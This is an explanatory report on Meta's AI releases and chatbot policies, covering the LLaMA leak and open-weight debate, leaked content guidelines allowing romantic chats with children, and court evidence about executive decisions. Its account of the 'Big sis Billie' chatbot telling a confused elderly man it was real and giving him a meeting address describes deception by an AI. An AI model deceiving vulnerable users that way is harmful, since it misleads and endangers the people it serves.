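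The senators inferred that Meta had made no such assessment from how little it had published. They said that it gave few details of testing apart from measurements of bias, while OpenAI had documented ChatGPT and GPT-4 at length. This slightly understates the testing in the LLaMA paper, which also covered toxicity and truthfulness. Meta published no assessment of misuse, but it may have made one. The senators' complaint about foresight is stronger, because they didn't need to know about Meta's internal discussions to see that files sent to many people might leak.

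The senators also gave the example of a request for a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to write and LLaMA wrote. One would expect this of a base model, and researchers could reasonably want such a model, but the senators were asking what would happen once everyone had it.

In their letter, Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that openness lets outside researchers find faults that companies miss, and that it could keep a few firms from dominating the field. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, whom it had consulted, whether it had considered keeping the model on its own machines, and what it had done since the leak to track misuse. They wanted answers by 15 June.

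No written answer to the letter seems to be public. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on it but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI". Without answers, outsiders can't tell who at Meta approved the release or whether anyone there objected.

Some developers thought the letter itself was the danger. Vipul Ved Prakash, the head of the company Together, called it a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology", according to HeySoCal. He also called worries about AI safety a "panicked response". Prakash had a stake in open models, as Together ran RedPajama, a project rebuilding LLaMA's training data so that others could make them.

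### Alpaca and LLaMA at home

In early March, people on Twitter complained that LLaMA produced rubbish, and shawwn traced this to poor default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly. After changing them, he thought LLaMA was close to GPT-3. Users still had to start a sentence for it to finish, and he guessed that a clever research group would need a year or so to give everyone their own ChatGPT.

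Researchers at Stanford University had produced a rough version by that spring. Their model, Alpaca, was the smallest LLaMA with further training on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2024). The Stanford researchers generated the examples with Self-Instruct, a method in which a language model writes most of them, so they didn't have to pay people to write them all. A Wikipedia article from May 2023, copied on iiab.live, described Alpaca as comparable to one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models "at a modest cost".

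The cost was modest because Meta had already paid for the expensive part, training the models, and anyone with the weights benefited from that spending for free. Training the smallest LLaMA took about 82,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour that shawwn quoted for such a chip, that comes to about $165,000, and the largest model would have cost about $2 million.

Stanford took down Alpaca's public demo soon after launch because it gave false information and troubling responses, as the senators noted. The episode resembled Galactica's but drew far less anger. It isn't clear how much Alpaca depended on the leak. Meta meant for university laboratories to apply for the weights, so Stanford could have built Alpaca without it. The leak mattered more for people without an institution, who could now copy Stanford's method.

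Other developers soon built their own variants. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared, and another model adapted Alpaca to Chinese. Programmers also worked to run LLaMA on ordinary computers. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the smallest model takes up about 13 gigabytes, but rounding the weights to four bits reduces that to less than four gigabytes. pyllama, a modified version of Meta's code, was advertised as able to run on a single graphics card with four gigabytes of memory. A free program called llama.cpp became popular for the same purpose. In April, Justine (2023) announced a change that let llama.cpp read the weights more efficiently and start faster, and told new users to request access from Meta.

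LLaMA would not have stayed exclusive for long even without the leak, because Touvron and colleagues had published their recipe and all the data was public. Another team used RedPajama's data to train an open copy, Open-LLaMA. The leak saved people months and a good deal of money.

### How much harm, and compared with what

When the weights appeared, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Three months later, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley could cite only two cases involving LLaMA itself: people using it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and the Alpaca demo. They acknowledged that the full extent of abuse "remains to be seen".

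This short list is weak evidence that little harm occurred. Nobody can tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it, and Meta has no records of what people do with LLaMA on their own computers. The senators knew more about the abuse of ChatGPT partly because a hosted service is easier to monitor than a downloaded file. But the lack of records isn't evidence of a hidden disaster either.

Even a good count of abuses wouldn't show how many would have happened anyway. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that open weights add beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed chatbots and their own effort. Estimating it for fraud requires knowing what limits fraudsters now. A free model helps them a lot if they struggle to write convincing messages, but much less if the hard part is getting past spam filters or collecting the money without being caught.

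Defenders of openness can cite the senators' own letter, which lists malware, phishing and financial fraud among the misuses of ChatGPT, a closed product. Shawwn thought it was "hard to use a language model for evil" because it takes talent and time that bad actors tend to lack. He gave one exception, a scam caller that never gets tired and can phone grandparents all day.

Critics answer that a company can close an abusive customer's account or improve its filters, while open weights remain available in their original form. Anyone who has the weights can train a model's safeguards away, though Fortune reported that supporters of open research hoped the leak would at least push developers to build safeguards.

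The LLaMA leak probably added little risk. The model was better than earlier open models but worse than ChatGPT, which was free to use, and the text it wrote could do only limited damage. This argument is specific to LLaMA, because the added risk from an open model depends on how far it exceeds what people already have and on whether more skill is what an attacker needs for the task. The mild outcome in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe to release a model that can carry out a cyberattack, and no evidence of how a still more capable system would behave in the hands of whoever downloaded it.

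### From Llama 2 to Muse Spark Open

The leak did not make Meta more restrictive. Within weeks of the senators' letter, VentureBeat reported that the company was preparing a version of the model for commercial use. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, and offered it in its instructions to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". People still requested access, waited for approval and received a link by email, but now they mainly had to accept a licence. Meta also supplied versions with further training, whereas the first LLaMA had been only a base model.

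This makes Meta's earlier caution harder to interpret. If the company was worried about misuse in February, it chose weak restrictions on access, and five months later it released a better model with most of them removed. Perhaps the leak persuaded Meta that wide access did little harm. Meta may also have seen how much unpaid work outsiders were doing on its model. Both explanations fit what happened, and the second could be true even if nobody at Meta had considered safety.

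Meta kept publishing weights through Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. By then the models had "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley", Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. Zuckerberg wrote in mid-2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta announced the first Muse Spark in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026 and did not release its weights. The closed release doesn't prove that Meta had become more cautious, because it had just spent billions on catching up and also had commercial reasons not to give the result to its rivals.

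Meta's short closed period ended on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) noted that it was the company's first open model in more than a year, and that Meta had trained it on text generated by the private Muse Spark models. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) described its licence as "permissive".

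On the same day, Zuckerberg presented wide access as a safety measure in *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote of "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and argued that concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions was itself dangerous. This argument is different from the one about marginal risk. Someone who agrees that open weights help some criminals could still accept it if they fear an unaccountable company or government more. It is less persuasive to someone who worries that nobody can control the AI, because spreading copies does not make any of them easier to control.

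In practice, Meta has been more selective than the essay suggests. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in early September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 through its own services and had not decided whether to publish the weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. The article also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, but not models it classes as carrying systemic risk, so publishing the weights would not exempt Meta's strongest models.

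Muse Spark 1.2 became Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms, and Meta published its weights on 15 October. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated this as a change of direction. The conditions include some commercial limits in the licence, though many developers can use the model for free. People outside Meta got a strong model, but one version behind the company's own.

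In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta acknowledged that open weights "carry their own considerations". It said that it had given the model extra safety training for that reason and that the model had met the thresholds in Meta's safety framework. The model has more than twelve times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA, yet it can run on two desktop Apple computers, and llama.cpp is among the programs that support it. The model card, a technical summary published with the weights, contains detailed test results, and Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon".

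## What the chatbot guidelines allowed and how Meta answered

Meta's researchers published their work on Galactica and LLaMA and let outsiders judge it, but the company kept the rules for its consumer chatbots confidential. The rules became public on 14 August 2025, when the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". On the same day, Horwitz published a second story, about a man who died after setting out to meet one of Meta's chatbots. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces both stories, which were part of the reporting on Meta that later won Horwitz and a colleague a Pulitzer Prize.

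### Acceptable and ideal replies

The document was more than 200 pages long and covered the Meta AI assistant as well as the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies to treat as acceptable when building and training these products.

Meta needed a rulebook because the second stage of a chatbot's training usually depends on human judgement. Typically, a contractor reads a sample reply and marks whether it breaks the rules, and the developer then trains the model to avoid similar replies to those that fail. Without written rules for the hard cases, two contractors could mark the same reply differently.

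Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of the Reuters story, quotes a caveat that the standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" replies. It is reasonable to separate acceptable replies from preferable ones, since rules like these set a minimum and a dull or tasteless answer can meet it without being what anyone wants. Labelling a reply acceptable did not tell anyone to make chatbots produce it, but it gave contractors no reason to mark the reply down, so training would not discourage it. The caveat helps Meta very little with the rules on children, because critics object to the minimum itself.

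### The rules on children

The guidelines allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, including role-play. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reported some of the sample lines that Meta had labelled acceptable for romantic role-play with a minor, including one in which the chatbot led the minor to a bed. The guidelines also let chatbots describe a child as attractive and approved a reply that praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old.

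The guidelines barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms that indicated the child was sexually desirable. Reuters quoted no equivalent limit for teenagers aged 13 to 17, who were old enough to use Meta's chatbots.

In his letter to Zuckerberg, Markey pointed out that Meta claims to keep children off its platforms, yet its guidelines repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking to them. The examples alone don't show bad faith, since children lie about their age and a careful company would plan for that. But someone at Meta imagined a conversation with an eight-year-old and then approved an indefensible reply.

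### Race, health and labelled falsehoods

The guidelines drew similar lines on other subjects:

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Race | An argument, on request, that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| Health | A made-up treatment for advanced cancer | Definitive advice, in words such as "I recommend" |
| False claims about a real person | A false story about a royal's sexual health, labelled as untrue | The same story without the label |
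| Sexualised images of a celebrity | A joke picture instead of the one requested | A nude or topless picture |
| Images of violence | An elderly person being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

The health rules look backwards, since they allowed a false cure but not a firm recommendation, and the false cure seems worse. The document said the false cure was allowed because "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Meta's staff had apparently asked whether a reply broke an existing rule, and false claims about cancer did not. Chats did open with a notice that answers might be inaccurate.

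Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' rules on speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material, such as the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post something troubling and one that produces it itself. Meta had spent years deciding which users' posts to leave up, and there is a case for tolerating a great deal when the words are someone else's. That habit may explain why the chatbot guidelines were so loose, though Meta's spokesman did not offer this explanation.

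### Meta's answer

The spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was authentic. He told Reuters that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that chatbots should never have been allowed to have such conversations with children. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

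Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them in early August. Stone said the company was still revising the document, but Meta declined to share the new version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters asked about, and it had no comment on the examples concerning race, the royal or violence. According to Horwitz, chatbots could still give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults.

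### Whether the passages were an error

Stone's word "erroneous" could mean that someone had added the examples by accident or without permission, or that the people responsible had accepted them and Meta now thought that was a mistake.

Meta's lawyers, public policy staff, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the document, which makes it less likely that its contents were an accident. But people who approve 200 pages don't necessarily read every example, and Reuters did not report what each of them had examined.

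The passages themselves are stronger evidence against an accident. The guidelines allowed romance with children in both a general rule and sample role-play, and a separate rule covered describing a child's looks. The limit at age 13 is the hardest part to explain as a mistake, because somebody must have decided how far a chatbot should go with a child.

Meta had also been warned about its chatbots. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of the sexually suggestive ones resembled children. Those stories gave Meta good reason to reread its rules on the subject, but the passages stayed in until a reporter asked about them.

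Stone may well have been right that the passages contradicted other Meta policies. That would still be a serious failure of review, because the people training Meta's chatbots would have been using a document that permitted what the company said it prohibited.

Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. Two of them said that in meetings in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded managers for being too cautious about releasing digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. These accounts are anonymous and don't connect Zuckerberg to the passages on children. Internal messages later disclosed in court are better evidence of what he decided. Still, the employees' accounts suggest why staff might have written lenient rules about romance.

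People at Meta most likely chose these rules deliberately, and the reviewers either agreed or did not look closely. Calling the rules an "error" is fair only in the sense that any bad decision is an error.

### What a written rule proves

Meta's staff had considered the case of a chatbot having a romantic conversation with a child and had written that this was acceptable. Meta can't defend this written rule as a rare failure. A single shocking reply would prove little about the company, because a chatbot's replies vary and the developer may have tried hard to prevent it.

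The guidelines are stronger evidence about Meta's intentions than Galactica's appendix on invented references, because they classed romantic replies to children as acceptable, whereas the Galactica team had measured a fault and tried to reduce it.

Such a rule can also keep the company from noticing a problem. If contractors check replies against the guidelines, a romantic reply to a child passes and isn't counted as a failure. Meta could then have had reassuring figures about a chatbot that most parents would find appalling. Willison, who called the document "grim", thought such documents were among the best guides to what behavior to expect from these systems, and wished AI companies would disclose more of them.

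The guidelines can't show how the chatbots behaved, since a model may be more cautious than its rules require or may break them. The published passages also don't identify who wrote the examples.

For people worried about larger dangers, the fact that Meta's reviewers approved these passages in the chatbot rules matters more than what the passages were about. Requiring a review would be an obvious remedy for a launch like Galactica's, which nobody outside the team seems to have had to approve. But how much a review helps depends on what the reviewers ask and whether they are willing to refuse. Still, judging sample dialogue is very different from testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the same company could do one badly and the other well.

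### A death in New Jersey

Horwitz's second story was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook from Piscataway, New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with a chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The original Billie was one of 28 AI characters Meta introduced in 2023, and it had the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. Meta deleted those characters within a year but kept a variant of Billie with a different picture. Users make most of the chatbots on Meta's platforms from a template, but Meta made this one itself.

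The transcript, which his family gave to Reuters, is only about a thousand words long. It begins with Wongbandue typing the letter "T", apparently by mistake. The chatbot soon became flirtatious, although he never said he wanted romantic role-play. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot said it had feelings for him and proposed meeting in person. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it told him it was and gave him a New York address and a door code.

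On the evening of 25 March 2025 he left to catch a train. His family had tried to talk him out of going and had hidden his phone. The police told them that they could not stop him. He was hurrying in the dark with a suitcase when he fell near a car park in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

He was on this errand because a chatbot had told him, a confused man, that a woman was waiting for him, though the fall that killed him could have happened on another errand. A notice at the top of the chat said that the messages came from AI and might be inaccurate, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed beneath Billie's name, near a blue tick like the ones Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

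Horwitz found no restriction in the guidelines on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users, so deleting the passages about children did not address the behaviour that had misled Wongbandue. Four months after his death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter and claiming to be real. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it allowed chatbots to tell users they were real.

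His daughter Julie said it was fine for a chatbot to tell her father what he wanted to hear, but asked, "why did it have to lie?" Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that the industry had an economic incentive to blur the line between people and chatbots, because users come back to something that makes them feel seen. She also thought placing chatbots among private messages, where people expect to find friends, made the confusion worse. Lee left Meta shortly before it dissolved the division in late 2023.

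### Senators, attorneys general and the FTC

Josh Hawley, one of the two senators who had written to Zuckerberg about LLaMA, now chaired the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. The day after the Reuters stories, Hawley (2025) announced an investigation into whether Meta's AI products enabled the exploitation or deception of children, and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He demanded every draft and final version of the guidelines by 19 September, along with risk reviews, anything prepared for senior leaders, and documents showing who had decided to remove the passages, when and why. The drafts would be the best test of Meta's explanation, because they could show when the passages were added and whether anyone objected.

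Later in August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies. Particle.news' *44 Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Over Child Safety Failures* reported that the attorneys general singled out Meta over the guidelines and warned all 13 companies that they would be held accountable for harm to children. *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* quoted Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, who said the rush to develop AI had led big technology companies to "recklessly put children in harm's way".

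Markey's letter followed on 8 September. He called the passages "inexplicable" even if Meta had included them by mistake, and asked how staff added examples to the document and who approved them. He also asked whether Meta used the guidelines in red-teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave. If those testers had treated romance with a child as acceptable, they could have seen a chatbot engage in it without reporting a problem.

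Markey had asked Meta in 2023 whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young people. He wrote that the company ignored the question, and concluded that it was either hiding such research or not doing any. Meta did answer another of his questions that year, confirming that it used teenagers' conversations to train its AI. The guidelines are good evidence that Meta's regard for child safety was badly inadequate, but they did set some limits, so they don't support Markey's broader verdict that it had none.

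The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry the same month. According to the FTC (2025), the commissioners voted 3–0 to order seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The seven were Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, Alphabet, Character Technologies, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

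The FTC used its power to require answers from companies for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Meta therefore had to respond, but the FTC was not accusing it of breaking the law. The FTC appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. A separate FTC investigation led to the subpoenas described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

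In August 2026 the California Attorney General announced a proposed settlement between Meta and a large coalition of states over features of Instagram and Facebook. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

### What Meta changed for teenagers

*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported that both companies added rules for teenagers' chats after the criticism. On 17 October 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described Meta's existing protections in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. They said Meta had designed its characters not to encourage self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. Teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, about subjects such as education, sport and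 hobbies, but not romance. Mosseri and Wang also promised controls that would let parents block particular characters or turn off private chats with all of them.

They wrote that Meta wanted its AI to avoid replies that would seem out of place in a film suitable for 13-year-olds. After an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the company later added a note saying that the film industry body had not endorsed Meta's settings or helped to write them.

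On 23 January 2026, before the promised controls on characters arrived, Meta announced that teenagers everywhere would lose access to AI characters in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* noted that this would also apply to users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software flagged as suspected teenagers. Both groups could still use the Meta AI assistant.

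Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge that the company had paused teenagers' access to its AI characters because it was developing new ones and did not want to build the parental controls twice. Communicate's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny* reported that the announcement came days before Meta went on trial in New Mexico over child safety. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that the trial caused the decision. Diallo's *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (2026) reported that Meta still wanted to develop characters for teenagers.

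The suspension was the strongest of the changes because it applied by default and didn't rely on parents. It also gave Markey part of what he had been requesting since 2023, though he wanted minors kept off the assistant too.

Most of the later measures concern Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (April 2026) announced that parents who supervise a teenager's account could see which topics the teenager had raised with the assistant in the past seven days. According to Meta, parents see at most ten topics at a time, such as school or health, but not the teenager's messages or the assistant's replies. The company also introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on AI for teenagers.

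Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, objected in its *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask Meta* (2026) that Meta was "once again putting the burden on parents" when it should have built a safe product. The criticism is persuasive because a list of topics helps only teenagers whose parents have set up supervision. Meta reported that the number of supervised teenagers in the United States had more than doubled in a year, but it did not say how many there were.

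In July, Meta (2026) announced alerts for supervising parents when a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Software flags the conversation, and a person reviews it before Meta sends the alert. Meta had also asked more than 75 mental health clinicians to assess the assistant's replies on these subjects. Parents could now choose a stricter setting in which Meta AI declines more requests. Meta also wrote in the announcement that even under the default setting, it trains the assistant "not to engage in sexual or romantic conversations with teens". This reverses the rule that Reuters had found a year earlier, and others can test whether Meta keeps to it.

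Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app on 5 October 2026, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). As of early December, teenagers can still use the assistant, but Meta does not appear to have announced a date for restoring their access to AI characters.

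## What emails and testimony in court show about who decided

Hawley and Markey both asked Meta who had approved the passages on children in its chatbot guidelines, and Meta does not appear to have answered in public. The best evidence so far comes from a lawsuit about social media that New Mexico filed in December 2023. The case later revealed messages by Meta's staff about companion chatbots, the first of them written a month after the suit was filed.

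### New Mexico's case

In 2023 investigators at the state's Department of Justice set up a social media profile for an invented 13-year-old girl. Adults began sending it images and solicitations almost immediately, according to Fortune (2026), and the investigators said none of Meta's safety systems caught them. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, sued Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms and for creating a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community.

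Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects companies from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice later explained to state legislators that Torrez's lawyers had instead based their case on Meta's own conduct, including how it designed Facebook and Instagram and what it told people about them.

Meta failed to move the case to federal court and then failed to have it dismissed. Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the trial in two. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a jury heard the consumer protection claims from 2 February to 24 March 2026, and Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May.

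Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, including private emails, in a process called discovery. The public usually sees these documents only if one side uses them in a court filing that the court lets people read. Torrez's office put Meta's messages about chatbots into a filing that became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the jury trial began and three days after Meta announced it was suspending teenagers' access to AI characters.

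### The messages of early 2024

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions. The full story, which LexisNexis republished, quotes several of the messages and supports a more complicated account than the headline suggests.

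Meta's staff worried both about teenagers flirting with romantic chatbots and about adults flirting with chatbots that play teenagers. It matters which of these a message is about.

Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that creating and marketing romantic under-18 characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block such characters because "it sexualizes minors."

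In February an unnamed employee passed on Zuckerberg's view that adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance, and that chatbots should not have "explicit" conversations, at least with younger teenagers. Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis on the point they had raised.

According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, however, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to explain its approach through principles of "choice and non-censorship" and to be "less restrictive than proposed". He also wanted to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex".

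The last of these remarks is about adults, and many people would agree that adults should be allowed to talk to a chatbot about sex. "Less restrictive than proposed" is harder to judge because Reuters did not describe the proposal. Zuckerberg may have been rejecting a request from safety staff to ban all sexual talk, which would be a strict rule for adults, or a request to keep teenagers away from romantic chatbots, which most parents would take for granted.

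In a March 2024 exchange, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that people under 18 would be allowed to use. One recalled having "pushed hard" for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but the leaders of the generative AI group refused, "stating Mark decision."

A switch for parents is a modest request, since it would not have stopped Meta from releasing companions or made them duller for adults. In October 2025, Meta promised parents a similar switch, which was much of what its own staff had asked for at least nineteen months earlier.

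Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was one of Meta's most senior executives and ran its global policy until early 2025, also had doubts. In an email, he worried that sexual interactions might become the main thing teenagers used the companions for. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, and he predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". His concern was at least partly for Meta's reputation.

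The Wall Street Journal had already reported, in April 2025, that Zuckerberg pushed staff to loosen the rules for chatbots to make the bots more engaging. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the decisions, and Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. The court documents fit both this report and what employees later told Reuters, that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for their caution. But some of the same people may have spoken to both news organisations, so the two reports aren't fully independent confirmation.

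### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman who had called the guidelines' examples erroneous, said that New Mexico was "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture." He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

Stone was right about the content of the messages. The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations, but Zuckerberg apparently gave Sinha and Davis what they wanted on romantic under-18 characters for adults. The Reuters headline alone does not convey this. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* was fairer, reporting both that he opposed explicit conversations with minors and that he rejected parental controls.

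Meta can also point out that Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing, so every statement about his views comes from someone else. The words "Mark decision" come from an employee repeating what the group's leaders said Zuckerberg had decided. Managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument, and these leaders may have stretched a general remark about being less restrictive into a ruling on parental controls.

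That is possible, but Meta could easily have said so, since Zuckerberg knows whether he made the decision. In the remarks Reuters quoted, Stone defended Zuckerberg on explicit chats and under-18 characters but did not mention parental controls. Zuckerberg most likely did refuse them, or at least made a decision that his product managers could reasonably read as a refusal.

Stone's defence has another weakness, because "explicit" covers much less than "romantic". An employee could have followed Zuckerberg's reported ban exactly and still written the guidelines' passages on romantic role-play with children, since those passages stopped short of explicit sex. The ban also applied to "at least" younger teenagers, which left it unclear whether older ones were covered.

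The direction on under-18 characters also did not work well. More than a year after Zuckerberg reportedly said that adults should not use such characters for romance, the Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots. Users create most of these characters, so a ban has little effect unless it is enforced.

The messages answer part of the senators' question by showing that Zuckerberg helped set the policy on sexual and romantic chatbots and that his wishes strongly influenced the people building them. No message Reuters quoted shows him reading or approving the guidelines' passages on children. LeCun does not appear in the quoted messages, in which safety and policy staff disagreed with product leaders about sex, parents and censorship.

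### What selected messages can prove

Torrez's lawyers had no duty to include anything that helped Meta, but some of their excerpts are still more reliable than others. A single authentic message is enough to prove that someone raised a problem on a particular date. Nothing else in Meta's files could change the fact that Sinha warned colleagues in January 2024, so Meta cannot now say that nobody foresaw trouble with romantic chatbots and minors.

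One excerpt can't prove how Meta usually treated its safety staff. Suppose they had asked for ten limits that winter and Zuckerberg had accepted eight. A filing that quoted only the two refusals would be accurate but badly misleading about the company. These numbers are invented, and the true ones may be much worse for Meta, but working them out would require seeing every proposal and every answer.

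Cuts within a document cause a similar problem. The published quotation about "choice and non-censorship" has a gap in the middle, and the full summary might make it look better or worse. Meta has the complete document and could release it, but may have legal reasons not to, so the fact that it hasn't is only weak evidence that the rest would not help the company.

We can infer little from the lack of messages from Zuckerberg himself, because chief executives often settle things by talking, and the February summary came from a meeting. Staff at a company that is often sued also know that a court may read their emails, so some have a reason to put objections in writing and others have a reason to write nothing.

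Trials expose some of these gaps because both sides question the witnesses. In New Mexico's trial, this questioning covered a much larger body of evidence about Meta's social media business. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court cited a June 2019 internal study in which teenagers made up 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", Meta's word for adults who behaved inappropriately towards children. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that one feature, People You May Know, was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

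Arturo Béjar, a former senior engineering director at Meta, testified about the company's recommendations. "If your interest is little girls," he said, "it will be really good at connecting you with little girls." Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told the jury that the company designs its apps to connect people with friends and family, not with predators. He also argued that Meta invests in safety because it is right and good for business, according to Newsday (2026).

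Huff was surely correct that Meta did not set out to help predators. The figures from 2019 and 2020 are serious because they show that Meta's staff had measured how its systems brought adults and children together well before anyone at the company proposed a romantic chatbot. When Zuckerberg and his product leaders made their decisions in 2024, the company already had long experience of how adults exploit its products to reach minors.

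### The verdict and the August order

Chatbots were a side issue in the cases against Meta, and they figured very differently in the three outcomes.

| Outcome in 2026 | Money | Main subject | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury verdict, 24 March | $375 million | Misleading statements and unfair practices | No part in how jurors counted violations |
| Judge's order, 6 August | $567 million | Public nuisance | One finding on sexualised chats, and new restrictions |
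| Settlement with 47 states, 26 August | Up to $17.1 billion | Compulsive use, deception and children's data | No ban on romantic chats with minors |

The jurors considered whether specific public statements by Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Davis had misled users about safety. Davis, whose public assurances the state attacked, had privately objected to sexualised characters. According to Newsday, jurors also considered how Meta enforced its ban on users under 13, how its algorithms favoured harmful content, and how much material about teenage suicide was on its platforms.

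To set the penalty, the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a Meta platform because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. They settled on 75,000, compared with about 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 who used Instagram monthly as of March 2024. They applied the maximum of $5,000 per child, for a total of less than a fifth of what the state had asked for. Juror Linda Payton said that the number of children was a compromise and that she thought each child was worth the maximum.

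Some of the trial evidence concerned chatbots, including figures from Meta's own red-teaming. But the jurors counted teenagers who used a platform without proper warning, not teenagers who had encountered a romantic chatbot, so the $375 million is not a judgment on the companions.

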